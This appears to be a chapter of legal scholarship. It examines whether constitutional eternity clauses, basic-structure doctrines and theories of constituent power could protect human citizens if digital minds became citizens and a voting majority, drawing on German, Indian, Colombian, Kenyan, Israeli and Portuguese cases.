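Only two of four attempts in the late 1980s to enfranchise foreign residents became law, according to bpb, the federal agency for civic education. Schleswig-Holstein gave local votes to citizens of six European countries after five years' residence, and Hamburg let foreigners vote for its district assemblies after eight. The Court annulled both laws on 31 October 1990. According to the Bremische Bürgerschaft, Bremen's state parliament, the central holding was that the people from whom state authority comes are the people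 of the Federal Republic of Germany. The Court took this to mean German nationals and certain refugees and expellees of German ethnic origin to whom the Basic Law gives the same status. Preuß (2012), in a legal opinion for the Bremen parliament, read the rulings as reserving elections to representative bodies at every level for Germans.

Supporters of the two laws had argued that people who live permanently under a government should have a say in it. The judges had some sympathy for this, but said the proper remedy was nationality law. Parliament could make naturalisation easier, and the new citizens would then be part of the people.

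The Court also remarked that its ruling did not stop Germany from amending the Basic Law to let citizens of other member states vote in local elections, which European governments were discussing at the time. Parliament passed such an amendment in 1992, and citizens of other EU countries can now vote in German local elections, but other foreigners still cannot. The Court's remark was about local elections and, in context, about other Europeans, and lawyers disagree about whether an amendment could go further. The Bundestag never debated a 1997 Bundesrat bill for wider local voting rights.

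An ordinary law that gave non-citizen AI systems the vote in federal elections would contradict the definition of the people in the 1990 rulings. A constitutional amendment to the same effect would be risky, since the Court has approved nothing comparable at national level. But the Bundestag could first make digital minds German citizens, because the Basic Law leaves the details of nationality mostly to ordinary statutes, which need only a simple majority. The 1990 rulings would then support their right to vote.

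One could object that the judges were thinking of a few million immigrants, and that a statute naturalising a billion digital minds at once would replace the people who made the Basic Law with a different people. A court might well use this objection against a government that mass-produced citizens to stay in power. It is harder to use against gradual naturalisation, in which each new citizen meets the same conditions as an immigrant. The Court has not said how quickly a people can change before it becomes a different one, and Article 20 sets no numerical limit.

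### Whether dignity is only for humans

Article 1 protects *die Würde des Menschen*, the dignity of the human being. The most literal reading covers only members of the human species. A 1975 abortion ruling supports this reading, because the Court held that dignity belongs to human life wherever it exists, whether or not its bearer is aware of that dignity. An embryo therefore qualified by being human, regardless of its abilities.

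The Court's account of what violates dignity suggests a wider reading of Article 1. Under the home-surveillance judgment, the state violates dignity when it treats someone as a mere object, or in a way that calls into question their quality as a conscious subject. A digital mind with experiences could be such a subject and could suffer from being treated as a tool. On this reading, Article 1 would still not protect the unfeeling artificial persons whom Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider fit for citizenship. But the same passage refers to the value of "all human beings as such", so the judgment does not settle whether Article 1 could protect digital minds.

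Under Article 19(3), Germany's basic rights already apply to domestic legal persons, such as companies, as far as the nature of each right allows. A company can own property and sue the state, but it has no human dignity. Digital minds could start in a similar position, with rights to property and a fair hearing but without Article 1's protection of dignity. An uploaded human would have a better claim to dignity than a designed AI, at least if the law treated her as the same person who was scanned.

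Parliament could also amend Article 1 to protect digital minds explicitly. The eternity clause would probably allow this, since extending dignity to others does not by itself reduce the protection of humans. Conflicts between two claims to dignity would be hard to resolve, because the usual principle that nothing outweighs dignity would apply equally to both.

The choice of reading also affects voting. If the equal vote comes from human dignity and digital citizens have none, a lawyer could argue that the clause does not guarantee them equal votes and that parliament may give human votes more weight. The Lisbon judgment makes this argument hard to sustain, because it requires all citizens to be equal before the law and gives each adult citizen an equal share of power. The argument would be much stronger if digital minds were residents with some rights but no citizenship. Humans would therefore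 need to think in advance about granting citizenship, much more than about the meaning of dignity.

### What humans would keep

A human minority could rely on the clause for protection against the worst treatment. Torture and slavery obviously violate dignity, and in the Court's view, so does killing innocent people to benefit a larger number. In 2006 it struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because this would use the passengers as mere means to save others. That reasoning would help humans if a digital majority argued that a trillion minds would gain from sacrificing a few million humans.

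The eternity clause would probably also protect a minimum income for humans. In 2010 the Court derived a right to such an income from dignity and the social state principle. It must cover physical survival and some participation in social, cultural and political life, and parliament must calculate it from people's actual needs. That standard would suit a mixed human and digital society, though it would not entitle humans to a generous share of a vastly richer economy.

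Property is much less secure. The 1991 ruling shows that an amendment can defeat even the claims of people who lost their land to a military occupation. A digital majority with two-thirds of both chambers could probably amend the constitution to impose a heavy wealth tax or put all land under public ownership, as long as everyone kept enough for a dignified life.

The clause also doesn't reserve any share of power for humans. It doesn't distinguish human citizens from digital ones, because in 1949 all citizens were human. The closest thing to an entrenched share is the role of the Länder, Germany's federal states, in legislation, which no amendment can abolish. Bremen has three votes in the Bundesrat for about 700,000 people and North Rhine-Westphalia has six for about 18 million, so Bremen has about thirteen times as many votes per resident. Defenders of a chamber reserved for humans could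 cite this as proof that the Basic Law tolerates unequal influence. But any German citizen may move to Bremen, while a human chamber would sort citizens by birth, which is much harder to reconcile with giving each citizen an equal share of power.

If humans amended the Basic Law to create such a chamber before any digital mind became a citizen, nobody would be unequal at first. But the first digital citizen could ask the Court to hold that the amendment violated Article 79(3), and would have a good case on the reasoning of the Lisbon judgment. A human power share would be safer in a new constitution, which Article 146 permits. The Court has left open whether the eternity clause would bind the people who made one.

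Even the ordinary electoral system would put humans at a disadvantage as their share of the electorate fell. A party usually needs 5% of the national vote to win seats in the Bundestag. Sixty million human voters would make up less than 5% of the electorate once there were more than 1.14 billion digital voters, and a party that only humans supported could then lose all its seats. Parties of recognised national minorities, such as the Danes of Schleswig-Holstein, are exempt from the threshold. Humans could ask for the same exemption, but it is in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority in the Bundestag could repeal.

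## Courts that strike down constitutional amendments

Germany's constitutional court has apparently never annulled a constitutional amendment, although the Basic Law explicitly forbids some. India's constitution has no unamendable clause, but its Supreme Court has annulled several amendments based on an implied limit, a restriction on the amending power that courts infer from the constitution as a whole. If courts everywhere accepted implied limits, humans might keep some protection against a digital majority even in countries whose constitutions contain no explicit ones.

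Lawyers use the term "unconstitutional constitutional amendment" for an amendment that a court holds invalid because of its content. The term sounds contradictory because an amendment is meant to change the constitution, and when two rules of equal rank conflict, courts normally follow the later one.

### Roznai's argument from delegation

Roznai replies that an amendment and the original constitution are not of equal rank. His argument has five premises:

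1. A people makes a constitution by exercising primary constituent power, which no earlier constitution binds.
2. The constitution gives some body, such as a parliament, the power to amend it. Roznai calls this secondary constituent power. The body can make constitutional law, as the people did, but only because the constitution lets it.
3. The amending body is therefore the people's agent and holds its power in trust for them.
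4. An agent must obey the written terms of the trust, including any unamendable clause. It also may not destroy what the people entrusted to it, even if the terms do not mention this.
5. Every constitution rests on some basic principles that give it its identity. Abolishing them replaces the constitution with a different one, even if most of the text survives.

It follows that an amendment abolishing a basic principle is void, whether or not the constitution's text forbids it. Roznai borrows a comparison from the French jurist Jacques Baguenard, in which the primary power puts up a building and the secondary power alters it.

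The weakest step in Roznai's argument is the one from delegation to unwritten limits. An owner can authorise an agent to do anything with a house, including knocking it down, and a constitution that allows changes to every article might be giving parliament the same freedom. Roznai answers that even an unlimited power to amend is only a power to amend, not to replace the constitution. This answer depends heavily on the meaning of "amend", and some constitutions, such as Switzerland's, expressly provide for their own total revision. Adrienne Stone seems right to conclude, in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments: Between Contradiction and Necessity* (2018), that Roznai has shown that unamendability is conceptually possible, but not that constitutional government requires it.

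Even if the argument succeeds, it offers humans limited protection. Roznai holds that only the primary power, which makes a constitution, can bind the secondary power, which amends it, so an amendment cannot make itself permanent. He applies this to the Corwin Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1861 to stop any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. He thinks a later amendment could have repealed it even if the states had ratified it. On his theory, a guarantee for humans that was added to an existing constitution by amendment could also be repealed, even if it declared itself unamendable. To make it permanent, humans would have to put it in a new constitution.

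Roznai also places amendment procedures on a spectrum, as Alec Duncan (2018) explains in the *New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law*. The more a procedure involves the public and resembles the making of a new constitution, the less closely he thinks judges should review the result. A digital majority that held a long public debate and then a referendum would face weaker review than a parliament acting alone, although humans would be outvoted either way.

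The amending body holds its power in trust for the people. Once digital minds are citizens, they are part of that people and may be nearly all of it. It would also be hard, then, to describe an amendment that most of them wanted as a betrayal of the people's trust.

### India's basic structure

India's Parliament can amend most of the constitution if two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members in each house agree. From 1951 it used this power to protect land reform from lawsuits based on the right to property. The Supreme Court of India recounted the resulting dispute in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993). The Court twice accepted such amendments, but in 1967 it held, by six votes to five, that Parliament could not take away or restrict any fundamental right. To avoid undoing years of land reform, it applied the new rule only to future amendments. Parliament responded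 in 1971 with the 24th Amendment, which declared that Parliament could amend any provision of the constitution.

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was already challenging the state's land reforms, and his case became the test of the new amendment. On 24 April 1973, according to The Quint, thirteen judges ruled by seven to six that Parliament could not amend the constitution's "basic structure". The majority also overruled the 1967 decision and upheld the 24th Amendment, so Parliament could again amend every article, including those on fundamental rights, as long as the constitution kept its identity. The judges did not agree on what the basic structure contained, but Chief Justice Sikri's list included the supremacy of the constitution, democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism.

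In 1976, during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, Parliament tried to abolish the basic structure doctrine through the 42nd Amendment, which declared the amending power unlimited and barred courts from questioning any amendment. The Supreme Court annulled both provisions in *Minerva Mills Ltd. v. Union of India* (1980). The majority reasoned that a body with a limited power cannot use that power to remove its limits, and held that "the power to destroy is not a power to amend." They also annulled a provision that would have let legislatures ignore the rights to equality and basic freedoms whenever a law pursued one of the constitution's social goals.

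The *Minerva Mills* principle would be valuable to a human minority. Without it, a digital majority could begin with a seemingly minor amendment to the amendment procedure, then use its new powers to do what the old procedure had prohibited. But the doctrine has done little to protect property, which many humans would live on. India's Parliament removed the right to property from the list of fundamental rights in 1978 and has never restored it.

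### Colombia, Kenya and Israel

The constitutional courts of Colombia and Benin have also invoked the idea, and *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria, 2018) compares both countries with India.

Colombia's 1991 constitution allowed presidents a single term. In 2004 Congress amended it so that Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, could run for a second. The Constitutional Court had already held that the power to reform the constitution did not include a power to replace it, but in 2005 it let this amendment stand because allowing one re-election left the constitutional system recognisable. Uribe's supporters then sought a referendum on a third term. In February 2010 the Court blocked the referendum by seven votes to two. The judges found serious irregularities in the campaign's funding and in the way Congress had passed the referendum law. They also thought twelve years in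 office would give one president too much influence over the bodies meant to check him. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

The Colombian ruling against a third presidential term is probably the doctrine's best success, since the judges stopped a change that might well have won a popular vote. It also shows how fine the distinctions can be, because nothing in the constitution's text explains why allowing two terms would amend it but allowing three would replace it.

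Kenya's Supreme Court rejected India's basic structure doctrine in 2022. The case concerned the Building Bridges Initiative, a package of 74 amendments supported by President Uhuru Kenyatta. Nineteen judges in three courts heard it within about a year, according to The Elephant's *The Kenyan Supreme Court's BBI Judgment* (2022). The High Court and the Court of Appeal held that Kenyans could change the constitution's basic structure only through their primary constituent power, which required civic education, public participation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. Six of the seven Supreme Court judges disagreed. The constitution already requires a referendum for changes to its most important provisions, and they saw no reason for judges to add further steps. The Court still blocked the package because the president had started it through a procedure reserved for ordinary citizens.

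Kenya's approach is easier to defend democratically than India's, but it would not protect humans once they were outnumbered as voters, because a digital majority that followed the procedure and won the referendum would get its amendment.

Israel has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* notes that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, can pass a Basic Law by a simple majority, though some contain provisions that require a larger one. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended a Basic Law by 64 votes to 0 while the opposition boycotted the vote. The amendment stopped courts from overturning decisions of the government or its ministers for being extremely unreasonable.

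All fifteen Supreme Court judges heard the challenge. On 1 January 2024 twelve held that the Court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, and the Court annulled the amendment by eight votes to seven. The majority thought it would severely damage Israel's core character as a democratic state. Two of the eight had retired in October and ruled within the three months that Israeli law gives retired judges to finish their cases. If they had missed that deadline, the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six.

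### Judges with the last word

One objection to the doctrine is that it lets judges overrule everyone else, including on questions about their own power. In 2015 India's Supreme Court annulled an amendment that would have ended senior judges' control over judicial appointments, though Parliament had passed it almost unanimously. Michael Hein (2017), reviewing Roznai's book in *Buchbesprechungen / Book Reviews*, describes how Bulgaria's constitutional court blocked much of a planned judicial reform in 2003 by reading the constitution's protected provisions very broadly. Hein thinks most of the judges were protecting the interests of a politicised judicial elite. He asks why a court should be a better guardian of the constitution than a blocking minority in parliament or the voters.

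Roznai accepts that judges can use unamendability as a "strategic trump card", but replies that they do not have the last word, because the people keep their primary power. A court that annuls an amendment only prevents the people's agent from doing what the people must do themselves, through a more demanding process. He also wants judges to intervene rarely, striking down only amendments that leave the constitution unrecognisable and upholding those that make an exception to a principle. In Duncan's example, an amendment against flag-burning would limit free expression without destroying it.

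Hein suggests that this reply needs a practical way for the people to act. Parliament might, for instance, be able to call a constitutional convention by the same majority it needs to amend the constitution. This would make the doctrine much more democratic but nearly useless to a permanent minority, because a digital supermajority whose amendment had failed in court could call a convention the next day. Roznai's best answer to the democratic objection assumes that a constitution cannot restrain the people when they replace it, though how far it can is a separate question.

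Critics also say that the limits are too vague. Hein points out that Roznai never lists the principles that every democracy should treat as unamendable, and that even an explicit clause leaves judges to decide what "democracy" or "human dignity" means. Roznai replies that judges should read the constitution as a whole and look for the principles that connect its parts and make it coherent, rather than pick out the articles they value most.

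Asking whether a provision belongs to a constitution's identity narrows the choice somewhat, since minor administrative rules could not plausibly qualify, but it doesn't settle the difficult cases. Indian judges split seven to six over whether their constitution had a basic structure, and Israeli judges split eight to seven over whether an amendment had damaged their country's basic structure. Kenya's highest court disagreed with two lower courts' reading of the same constitution.

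Judges are also unlikely to use such a power in every case where the theory calls for it. *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2025) argues that constitutional courts have built up this authority by choosing carefully when and how to exercise it, which limits the backlash. This caution is sensible because courts depend on other branches to carry out their rulings, but it would also lead them to avoid confronting a united digital majority.

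### How often courts enforce the limits

Roznai found unamendable clauses in 76 of the 143 most recent constitutions in his count, but European courts seldom enforce such limits. Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examined 114 decisions by Europe's highest courts between 1945 and 2016. Judges relied on an entrenchment clause to annul an amendment in 28 of them, mostly in central and eastern Europe, including Turkey, after 1990. Besides unamendable clauses, Hein's category includes provisions that only make certain parts of a constitution harder to amend than the rest. He judges that about a third of the 28 rulings protected something essential, such as democracy or human rights, and that most of the others illegitimately restricted democratic self-government.

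On Hein's figures, Europe's entrenchment clauses produced nine or ten useful court rulings in seven decades. Hein judged which rulings were useful, and other scholars might classify some of them differently. The count also leaves out amendments that were never attempted because of the clauses, and Roznai thinks the clauses do deter some. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that courts routinely protect constitutions from majorities.

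A 2009 Czech case, one of the better-known annulments, shows what can go wrong. The main parties had agreed to end a political crisis by shortening parliament's term and holding early elections, as they had done in 1998, but the Constitutional Court annulled the one-off constitutional act that allowed this and cancelled the elections. *The Eternity Clause* (Ondřej Preuss, 2019) reports that the Court has since become more cautious.

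Unamendable principles can also be used against minorities. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) cites a count of 27 party bans in Turkey between 1961 and 2019, which targeted Kurdish parties accused of threatening the country's unamendable territorial integrity and Islamist parties accused of threatening its unamendable secularism. If a constitution made the equality of human and digital citizens unamendable, a court could similarly treat a party that campaigned for privileges for humans as a threat to that principle.

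Judges can weaken entrenchment as well as strengthen it. Fiji's 2013 constitution required three-quarters of members of parliament and three-quarters of all registered voters to approve an amendment, which made change practically impossible. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Amending Fiji's 'Unamendable' Constitution* describes how the government asked the Supreme Court for relief from these requirements. In August 2025 the court lowered them to two-thirds of members and a simple majority in a referendum. Many Fijians welcomed the decision because a military-backed government had imposed the constitution. A digital majority might similarly object that a constitution written only by humans had been imposed on it.

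### The princes who lost their guarantee

Before independence, princes ruled 554 states that covered nearly half of India's territory and held over a quarter of its people. Almost all of them joined the new country between 1947 and 1949 and gave up their power to govern. In return, India promised each ruler a "privy purse", an annual payment free of income tax, along with personal privileges. Article 291 of the constitution guaranteed the payments, and Article 362 required legislatures to have due regard to the privileges.

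Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated the mergers, told the Constituent Assembly in October 1949 that the payments were the price of a bloodless revolution and that failing to honour them would be "a breach of faith". The payments were small, at about 58 million rupees a year, or roughly a sixth of a rupee for each Indian, and were due to shrink with every generation.

By the late 1960s many politicians wanted to end the payments to the princes. In a Rajya Sabha (1968) debate, one member of the upper house argued that no assurance to the princes could override the basic principle that all citizens are equal before the law. In September 1970 an amendment to abolish the payments failed in that house, a fraction of a vote short of two-thirds. The president then withdrew recognition from every prince. In December the Supreme Court held this unlawful, with two judges dissenting, and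 the payments resumed.

Indira Gandhi won a large majority three months later, and in December 1971 Parliament passed the 26th Amendment, which deleted both articles. In her statement of reasons, printed with *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, she called the princes' position incompatible with "an egalitarian social order". The supermajority rule and the Court had together delayed abolition by about fifteen months.

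A former co-ruler of the small state of Kurundwad sued over the amendment in 1972, and the Supreme Court ruled on it in *Raghunathrao* in 1993. His lawyers had a respectable case, since the articles were part of the original constitution, used the word "guaranteed", and recorded the bargain that had helped to unite the country. All five judges rejected the challenge. They held that the constitution kept its identity without the two articles, that courts could not turn a moral obligation into a legal one, and that abolishing princely privileges served equality. They also refused to speculate about whether the articles should have survived as special provisions for a minority. Justice Mohan added that the state could always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest.

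Humans who accepted a digital majority in exchange for constitutional guarantees would be making much the same bargain as the princes, giving up power first and relying on a written promise afterwards. The princes' payments were tiny, but Parliament abolished them because it objected to the privilege more than to the expense. The guarantees to humans would therefore not be safe just because a rich digital economy could honor them for a tiny fraction of its income.

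The princes' case differs in important ways. The princes were a few hundred families, many of them still wealthy, and losing the payments did not threaten their lives. India's constitution also did not declare Articles 291 and 362 unamendable. If it had, the judges would have had to explain why that clause did not apply as written, which is much harder than finding that an ordinary article was not part of the constitution's basic structure.

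A court that followed *Raghunathrao* would therefore probably distinguish between human guarantees. It could treat a right to subsistence as basic, especially if digital citizens had an equivalent right suited to their own needs, because the principle would then apply to everyone. A human chamber or extra weight for human votes would look much more like a princely privilege, because it too would depend on birth. Drafters could improve such a provision's chances by stating that it was meant to protect people who could not otherwise protect themselves. The Indian government complained that the princes' privileges no longer had any purpose, whereas humans could argue that theirs became more necessary as the digital population grew.

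### If most judges were digital minds

Preuss cites the Czech lawyer Zdeněk Kühn's observation that the United States Supreme Court could hardly have declared racial segregation unconstitutional in the late nineteenth century, because most of society and the whole political elite would have refused to accept it. Judges share the assumptions of their time, and in Preuss's view an eternity clause is safe only while most of the elite and the public share its values. The assumptions of a largely digital society would influence its human judges too, so keeping humans on the bench might protect human privileges less than one would expect.

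Digital judges could scrupulously enforce a guarantee for humans because the constitution required it. But deciding whether a principle is basic takes more than reading the text. Judges who had never needed food, or who regarded human ancestry as a historical curiosity, might sincerely conclude, without any hostility to humans, that a human veto was not basic, as the Indian judges concluded about the privy purse. On a court divided as closely as India's in 1973 or Israel's in 2024, one such judge could change the result.

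Copying digital judges makes the choice of judges more important. A court made up of fifteen copies of one judge might reach the same conclusion every time, without the disagreements usual among fifteen human judges, so whoever selected the original would in effect appoint the whole court. Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* analysed 153 European decisions and found that politicised appointments were already one of the three main influences on courts' behaviour, along with the level of democracy and the fragmentation of the party system. A constitution could require judges to have separate origins, but slightly altered copies might evade that rule as easily as they would evade vote-sharing.

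One possible advantage of digital judges for humans is that they need not grow old. A human majority could choose judges committed to guarantees for humans, and those judges could serve for centuries, as long as their views stayed the same. A later majority could try to introduce a term limit by amendment, but the same judges would have to decide whether that damaged the independence of the courts.

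No judge on a court of humans and digital minds would be neutral, because each would belong to one of the two groups. A constitution could require most of the human judges to agree before the court upheld any amendment that reduced humans' rights. That rule would itself be a human privilege, and if a digital majority voted to abolish it, a mostly digital court might have to decide whether the rule was part of the constitution's basic structure.

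## Can a constitution forbid its own repeal?

An unamendable clause protects humans only while it remains part of the constitution. A digital majority could try to remove it by amendment, or adopt a new constitution that left it out. Careful drafting can block amendment, at least formally, but many theorists think it can't block replacement, because the power to make a constitution belongs to the people, most of whom might by then be digital.

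### Repeal in two steps

Suppose a constitution contains these three articles:

- Article 10: Every human has a right to an income sufficient to live on.
- Article 90: Parliament may amend this constitution by a two-thirds majority.
- Article 91: No amendment may alter Article 10.

If digital minds hold 70 of the 100 seats in parliament and vote to delete Article 10, a court can annul the amendment under Article 91. But Article 91 protects only Article 10, so they can first delete Article 91 by 70 votes to 30, then delete Article 10 by the same margin. Each vote complies with the constitution as it stands at the time, and both could happen on the same afternoon unless the constitution imposes a waiting period.

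An Article 92 forbidding changes to Article 91 would not help much, because the majority would delete Article 92 first. The drafters could add more such articles, but the last one would always be unprotected.

Portugal used a version of this method in 1989. Its 1976 constitution, written after a military coup had ended almost five decades of right-wing dictatorship, described the nationalisation of industry as an irreversible conquest of the working classes. Article 290 listed the matters that amendments had to respect. These included the republic, civil liberties and independent courts, but also collective ownership of the means of production, central economic planning, and a role for grass-roots committees in local government. The constituent assembly approved the list with hardly any debate. According to Almeida Santos (1988), in *Los limites materiales de la revisión constitucional*,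 only five deputies dissented, all from the conservative CDS, and they opposed the paragraph on collective ownership. Yet the CDS was the only party whose draft constitution had contained such a list.

Thirteen years later the two largest parties, whose agreement any amendment needed, no longer wanted a socialist economy. Botelho (2019), in *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis*, describes how a single revision rewrote the list and the economic articles it had protected. The list no longer mentions the committees, and now requires only that public, private and cooperative ownership coexist and that any economic plans fit within a mixed economy.

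Botelho thinks the Portuguese constitution does not seem to allow both steps in the same revision. Parliament must normally wait five years between revisions, unless four-fifths of its members agree to act sooner, so making two separate revisions could have taken much longer. But Roznai points out that nobody asked the Constitutional Court to review the change. The case is good evidence that politicians will rewrite an unamendable list when the main parties agree, but weak evidence of how a court would respond if a threatened minority sued.

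### Clauses that protect themselves

The obvious remedy is to make the clause cover itself. If Article 91 read "No amendment may alter Article 10 or this article", deleting Article 91 would be as unlawful as deleting Article 10.

The drafters would still have to guard against changes to Article 90. A majority could leave the other two articles alone and amend Article 90 to create a "total revision" procedure, by which parliament could replace the whole constitution. Article 91 mentions only amendments, so the majority could argue that it did not apply. A safer clause would forbid parliament to remove the guarantee by any procedure or to create a new procedure for removing it.

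Most of the world's unamendable clauses do not expressly protect themselves from repeal. Germany's Article 79(3) does not, though most German lawyers read it as if it did. Roznai thinks courts should read all such clauses this way. In his view, repealing the clause first is a "fraud upon the constitution", because it achieves indirectly what the constitution forbids anyone to do directly. He adds that a clause parliament could repeal by the ordinary procedure would be almost meaningless.

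Roznai accepts that even a repealable clause has some value. It adds a stage to the amendment process, makes people debate the protected principle openly, and may cause politicians to hesitate. This would help humans if the digital majority were narrow or divided, but it would not help much against a majority that could produce the same 70 votes twice.

Botelho has more sympathy for the two-step method, although she calls it ungainly. If a majority cannot remove an obsolete clause by amendment, it can only replace the whole constitution, which is likely to do more damage to legal and social stability. Suppose a digital majority objects only to a human minority's veto, and not to the rights to life and subsistence. If the veto is repealable, humans may lose only the veto. But if it is absolutely unamendable, the majority has a reason to replace the constitution, which would open every guarantee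 to renegotiation. Drafters might therefore do better to reserve self-protecting clauses for the guarantees that humans could not live without.

### Ross's puzzle

Some philosophers have doubted whether a legal rule can apply to itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross set out the problem in 1969, and the philosopher Peter Suber replied at length in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990).

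Ross thought a sentence about itself was meaningless. He argued that to find out what "this article" refers to, we have to look at the article, which contains the phrase "this article", so we have to look again, without end. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, answered that a rule such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has definite content because it also refers to other things. Suber reports in *Self-Application* that Ross then narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves. The narrower objection does not apply to the improved Article 91, which also refers to Article 10.

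Ross's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose parliament uses Article 90 to raise its own threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters. Ross would set out the change as a deduction:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of members approve it (the old Article 90).
2. Two-thirds of members have approved a new Article 90.
3. Therefore the new Article 90 is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of members approve it.

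The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. The contradiction remains even if the two rules apply at different times, because the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, which must therefore stay as a premise.

On this reasoning alone, nobody could use a two-thirds amendment rule to replace that same rule, whether humans wanted a stricter one or a digital majority wanted a looser one. Ross avoided that result by assuming an unwritten, unchangeable rule above every constitution. It requires people to obey the authority named in the amending clause until that authority names a successor.

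Suber thinks Ross invented this rule to rescue his theory. He argues that Ross mistakenly treated law as a branch of logic. By Suber's count, 47 of the 50 American states have used their amending clauses to change those same clauses, and no court has struck down such a change as contradictory. Ross's model also implies that every valid law must follow from an earlier valid law. Since no country's laws go back forever, no country would have any valid law.

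This seems a good answer to Ross. Suber also concludes that law "can tolerate paradox but cannot tolerate immutability", so that later generations can lawfully change even a clause that protects itself. But his evidence here is much thinner. The 47 states mostly changed clauses that were not unamendable. His best American example, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, is New Mexico, whose constitution allows only a convention to change the section on how ordinary amendments work. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal this restriction. But the restriction did not protect itself, the opinion was only advisory, and attempts to repeal the restriction failed in 1965, 1970 and 1971. Suber himself calls this a small sample.

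### The rule that no constitution contains

Suber's broader claim rests on Hart's account of what makes anything law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that every legal system has an ultimate "rule of recognition", which officials use to decide what counts as valid law. A German judge might apply a parking regulation because a statute authorises it, and accept the statute because the Basic Law authorises it. The Basic Law itself is valid because German judges and officials treat it as the highest law and most people obey the laws it authorises, not because a higher law authorises it.

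A constitution can therefore protect all its own articles, but not the practice of treating it as law. Suppose in our example the digital majority passes an amendment deleting Article 10 and the improved Article 91. The amendment is plainly unlawful, yet the courts uphold it, the treasury stops paying humans, and officials everywhere work from the new text. Lawyers could say for some time that Article 10 was still in force, but if nobody in authority agreed with them for fifty years, then on Hart's theory they would be wrong. Roznai explains that the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen similarly thought a rule could validly declare itself unrepealable but would lose its validity if people stopped observing it.

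Acceptance by officials can also strengthen a constitution. Hart observed that when courts decide new questions about the most fundamental rules, they may get their authority to do so only afterwards, when others accept the decision. Suber's *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* quotes him as writing that here "all that succeeds is success". The Indian judges who announced the basic structure doctrine in 1973 had no text to rely on. The doctrine is Indian law today because later judges and governments accepted it.

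Self-protecting clauses are still useful despite Hart's point. German officials have accepted Article 79(3) for more than 75 years, and clear wording makes it harder for a judge to uphold a forbidden amendment in good faith. But the protection depends on what officials accept, and in a largely digital society most officials would probably be digital too.

### The people as makers of constitutions

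The majority could claim to be the people, with the right to make a new constitution, instead of claiming only to use the power to amend the existing one.

The classic statement of a nation's right to change its constitution is in *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet that the French priest Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès published in January 1789. The king had summoned the Estates General, an assembly in which the clergy, nobles and commoners traditionally had one vote per group. Sieyès put the first two groups at about 200,000 people and the commoners, the Third Estate, at 25 million or more, so the first two could together outvote almost the whole country. He argued that a constitution binds the government but not the nation, which exists before it and whose will "is always legal".

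Sieyès argued for an overwhelming majority against a minority with an old constitutional veto. Digital citizens facing a human chamber could make almost the same argument.

The French constitution of 1791 recognised the nation's permanent right to change its constitution but sought stability through a slow amendment procedure. Antoine Barnave, a deputy, justified this by distinguishing the power to make partial changes from the power to make a total one. As Roznai recounts, he held that a constitution could regulate the first, but that nobody could predict or control the second, because it belonged to the nation itself.

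Carl Schmitt revived the distinction in the 1920s. He held that a people's basic decisions were beyond amendment only because they belonged to the people, who could always decide again. His theory therefore protects a constitution's core from parliament but not from the people. Schmitt also held that a democratic people must be homogeneous, and that a democracy must be ready to exclude those who are too different. This argument could be used to exclude digital minds, but it would equally justify a digital majority in excluding humans it found too different.

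Roznai defends unamendability by treating the amending body as the people's agent. He accepts that an unamendable clause cannot bind the people themselves, and writes that "even rocks cannot withstand the volcanic outburst of the primary constituent power". He therefore avoids the term "eternity clause".

A new constitution may still face external limits. Botelho mentions peremptory norms of international law, the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. These would protect humans from the worst that a digital majority might do, as long as states were willing to enforce them, but they don't guarantee anyone a share of political power.

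### Germany's exit clause

The Basic Law provides for its own replacement. Under Article 146, it ceases to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The 1949 drafters regarded the Basic Law as provisional and expected a permanent constitution to follow reunification. In 1990, however, East Germany joined the Federal Republic under the existing text. Parliament kept Article 146 and added wording to say that German unity had been achieved.

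German lawyers disagree about whether a successor constitution would have to respect Article 79(3), the eternity clause. The wording suggests that it would not, because the clause prohibits certain amendments "to this Basic Law", and a new constitution is not an amendment. Those who think it would be bound reply that the present Article 146 comes from a 1990 amendment, and that parliament could not lawfully use an amendment to create a way around the eternity clause. The 1949 text weakens that argument, because it already let the German people replace the Basic Law and did not mention preserving any of its principles. A better argument for the stricter view is that the original Article 146 was meant for reunification and had served its purpose once that happened.

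In its Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether dignity, freedom and equality bind even the constituent power. It suggested that they might, because they are universal, at least if the new constitution claimed legal continuity with the old one. Judges who took this view would have to act before the new constitution took effect, perhaps by stopping a referendum, since it could abolish their court.

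Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law doesn't say who may start the process of replacing it or how large a majority is needed. If a simple majority in a referendum were enough, just over 60 million digital citizens voting together could replace the Basic Law against the wishes of all 60 million human voters. To amend it, they would need about twice that number to win two-thirds of the Bundestag, and would then still need the Bundesrat's approval. So replacing the Basic Law, which can remove every guarantee, might be easier for them than amending it, which cannot change the eternity clause. Drafters who want to protect humans should at least specify a demanding procedure for replacement, even though theorists in Sieyès's tradition would deny that it binds anyone.

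### Who are the people?

Under all these theories, the people have final authority. The Basic Law's guarantees for humans, like any others, can therefore outlast a digital majority only if it is clear who counts as the people. The two obvious answers both cause problems for a guarantee meant to protect humans.

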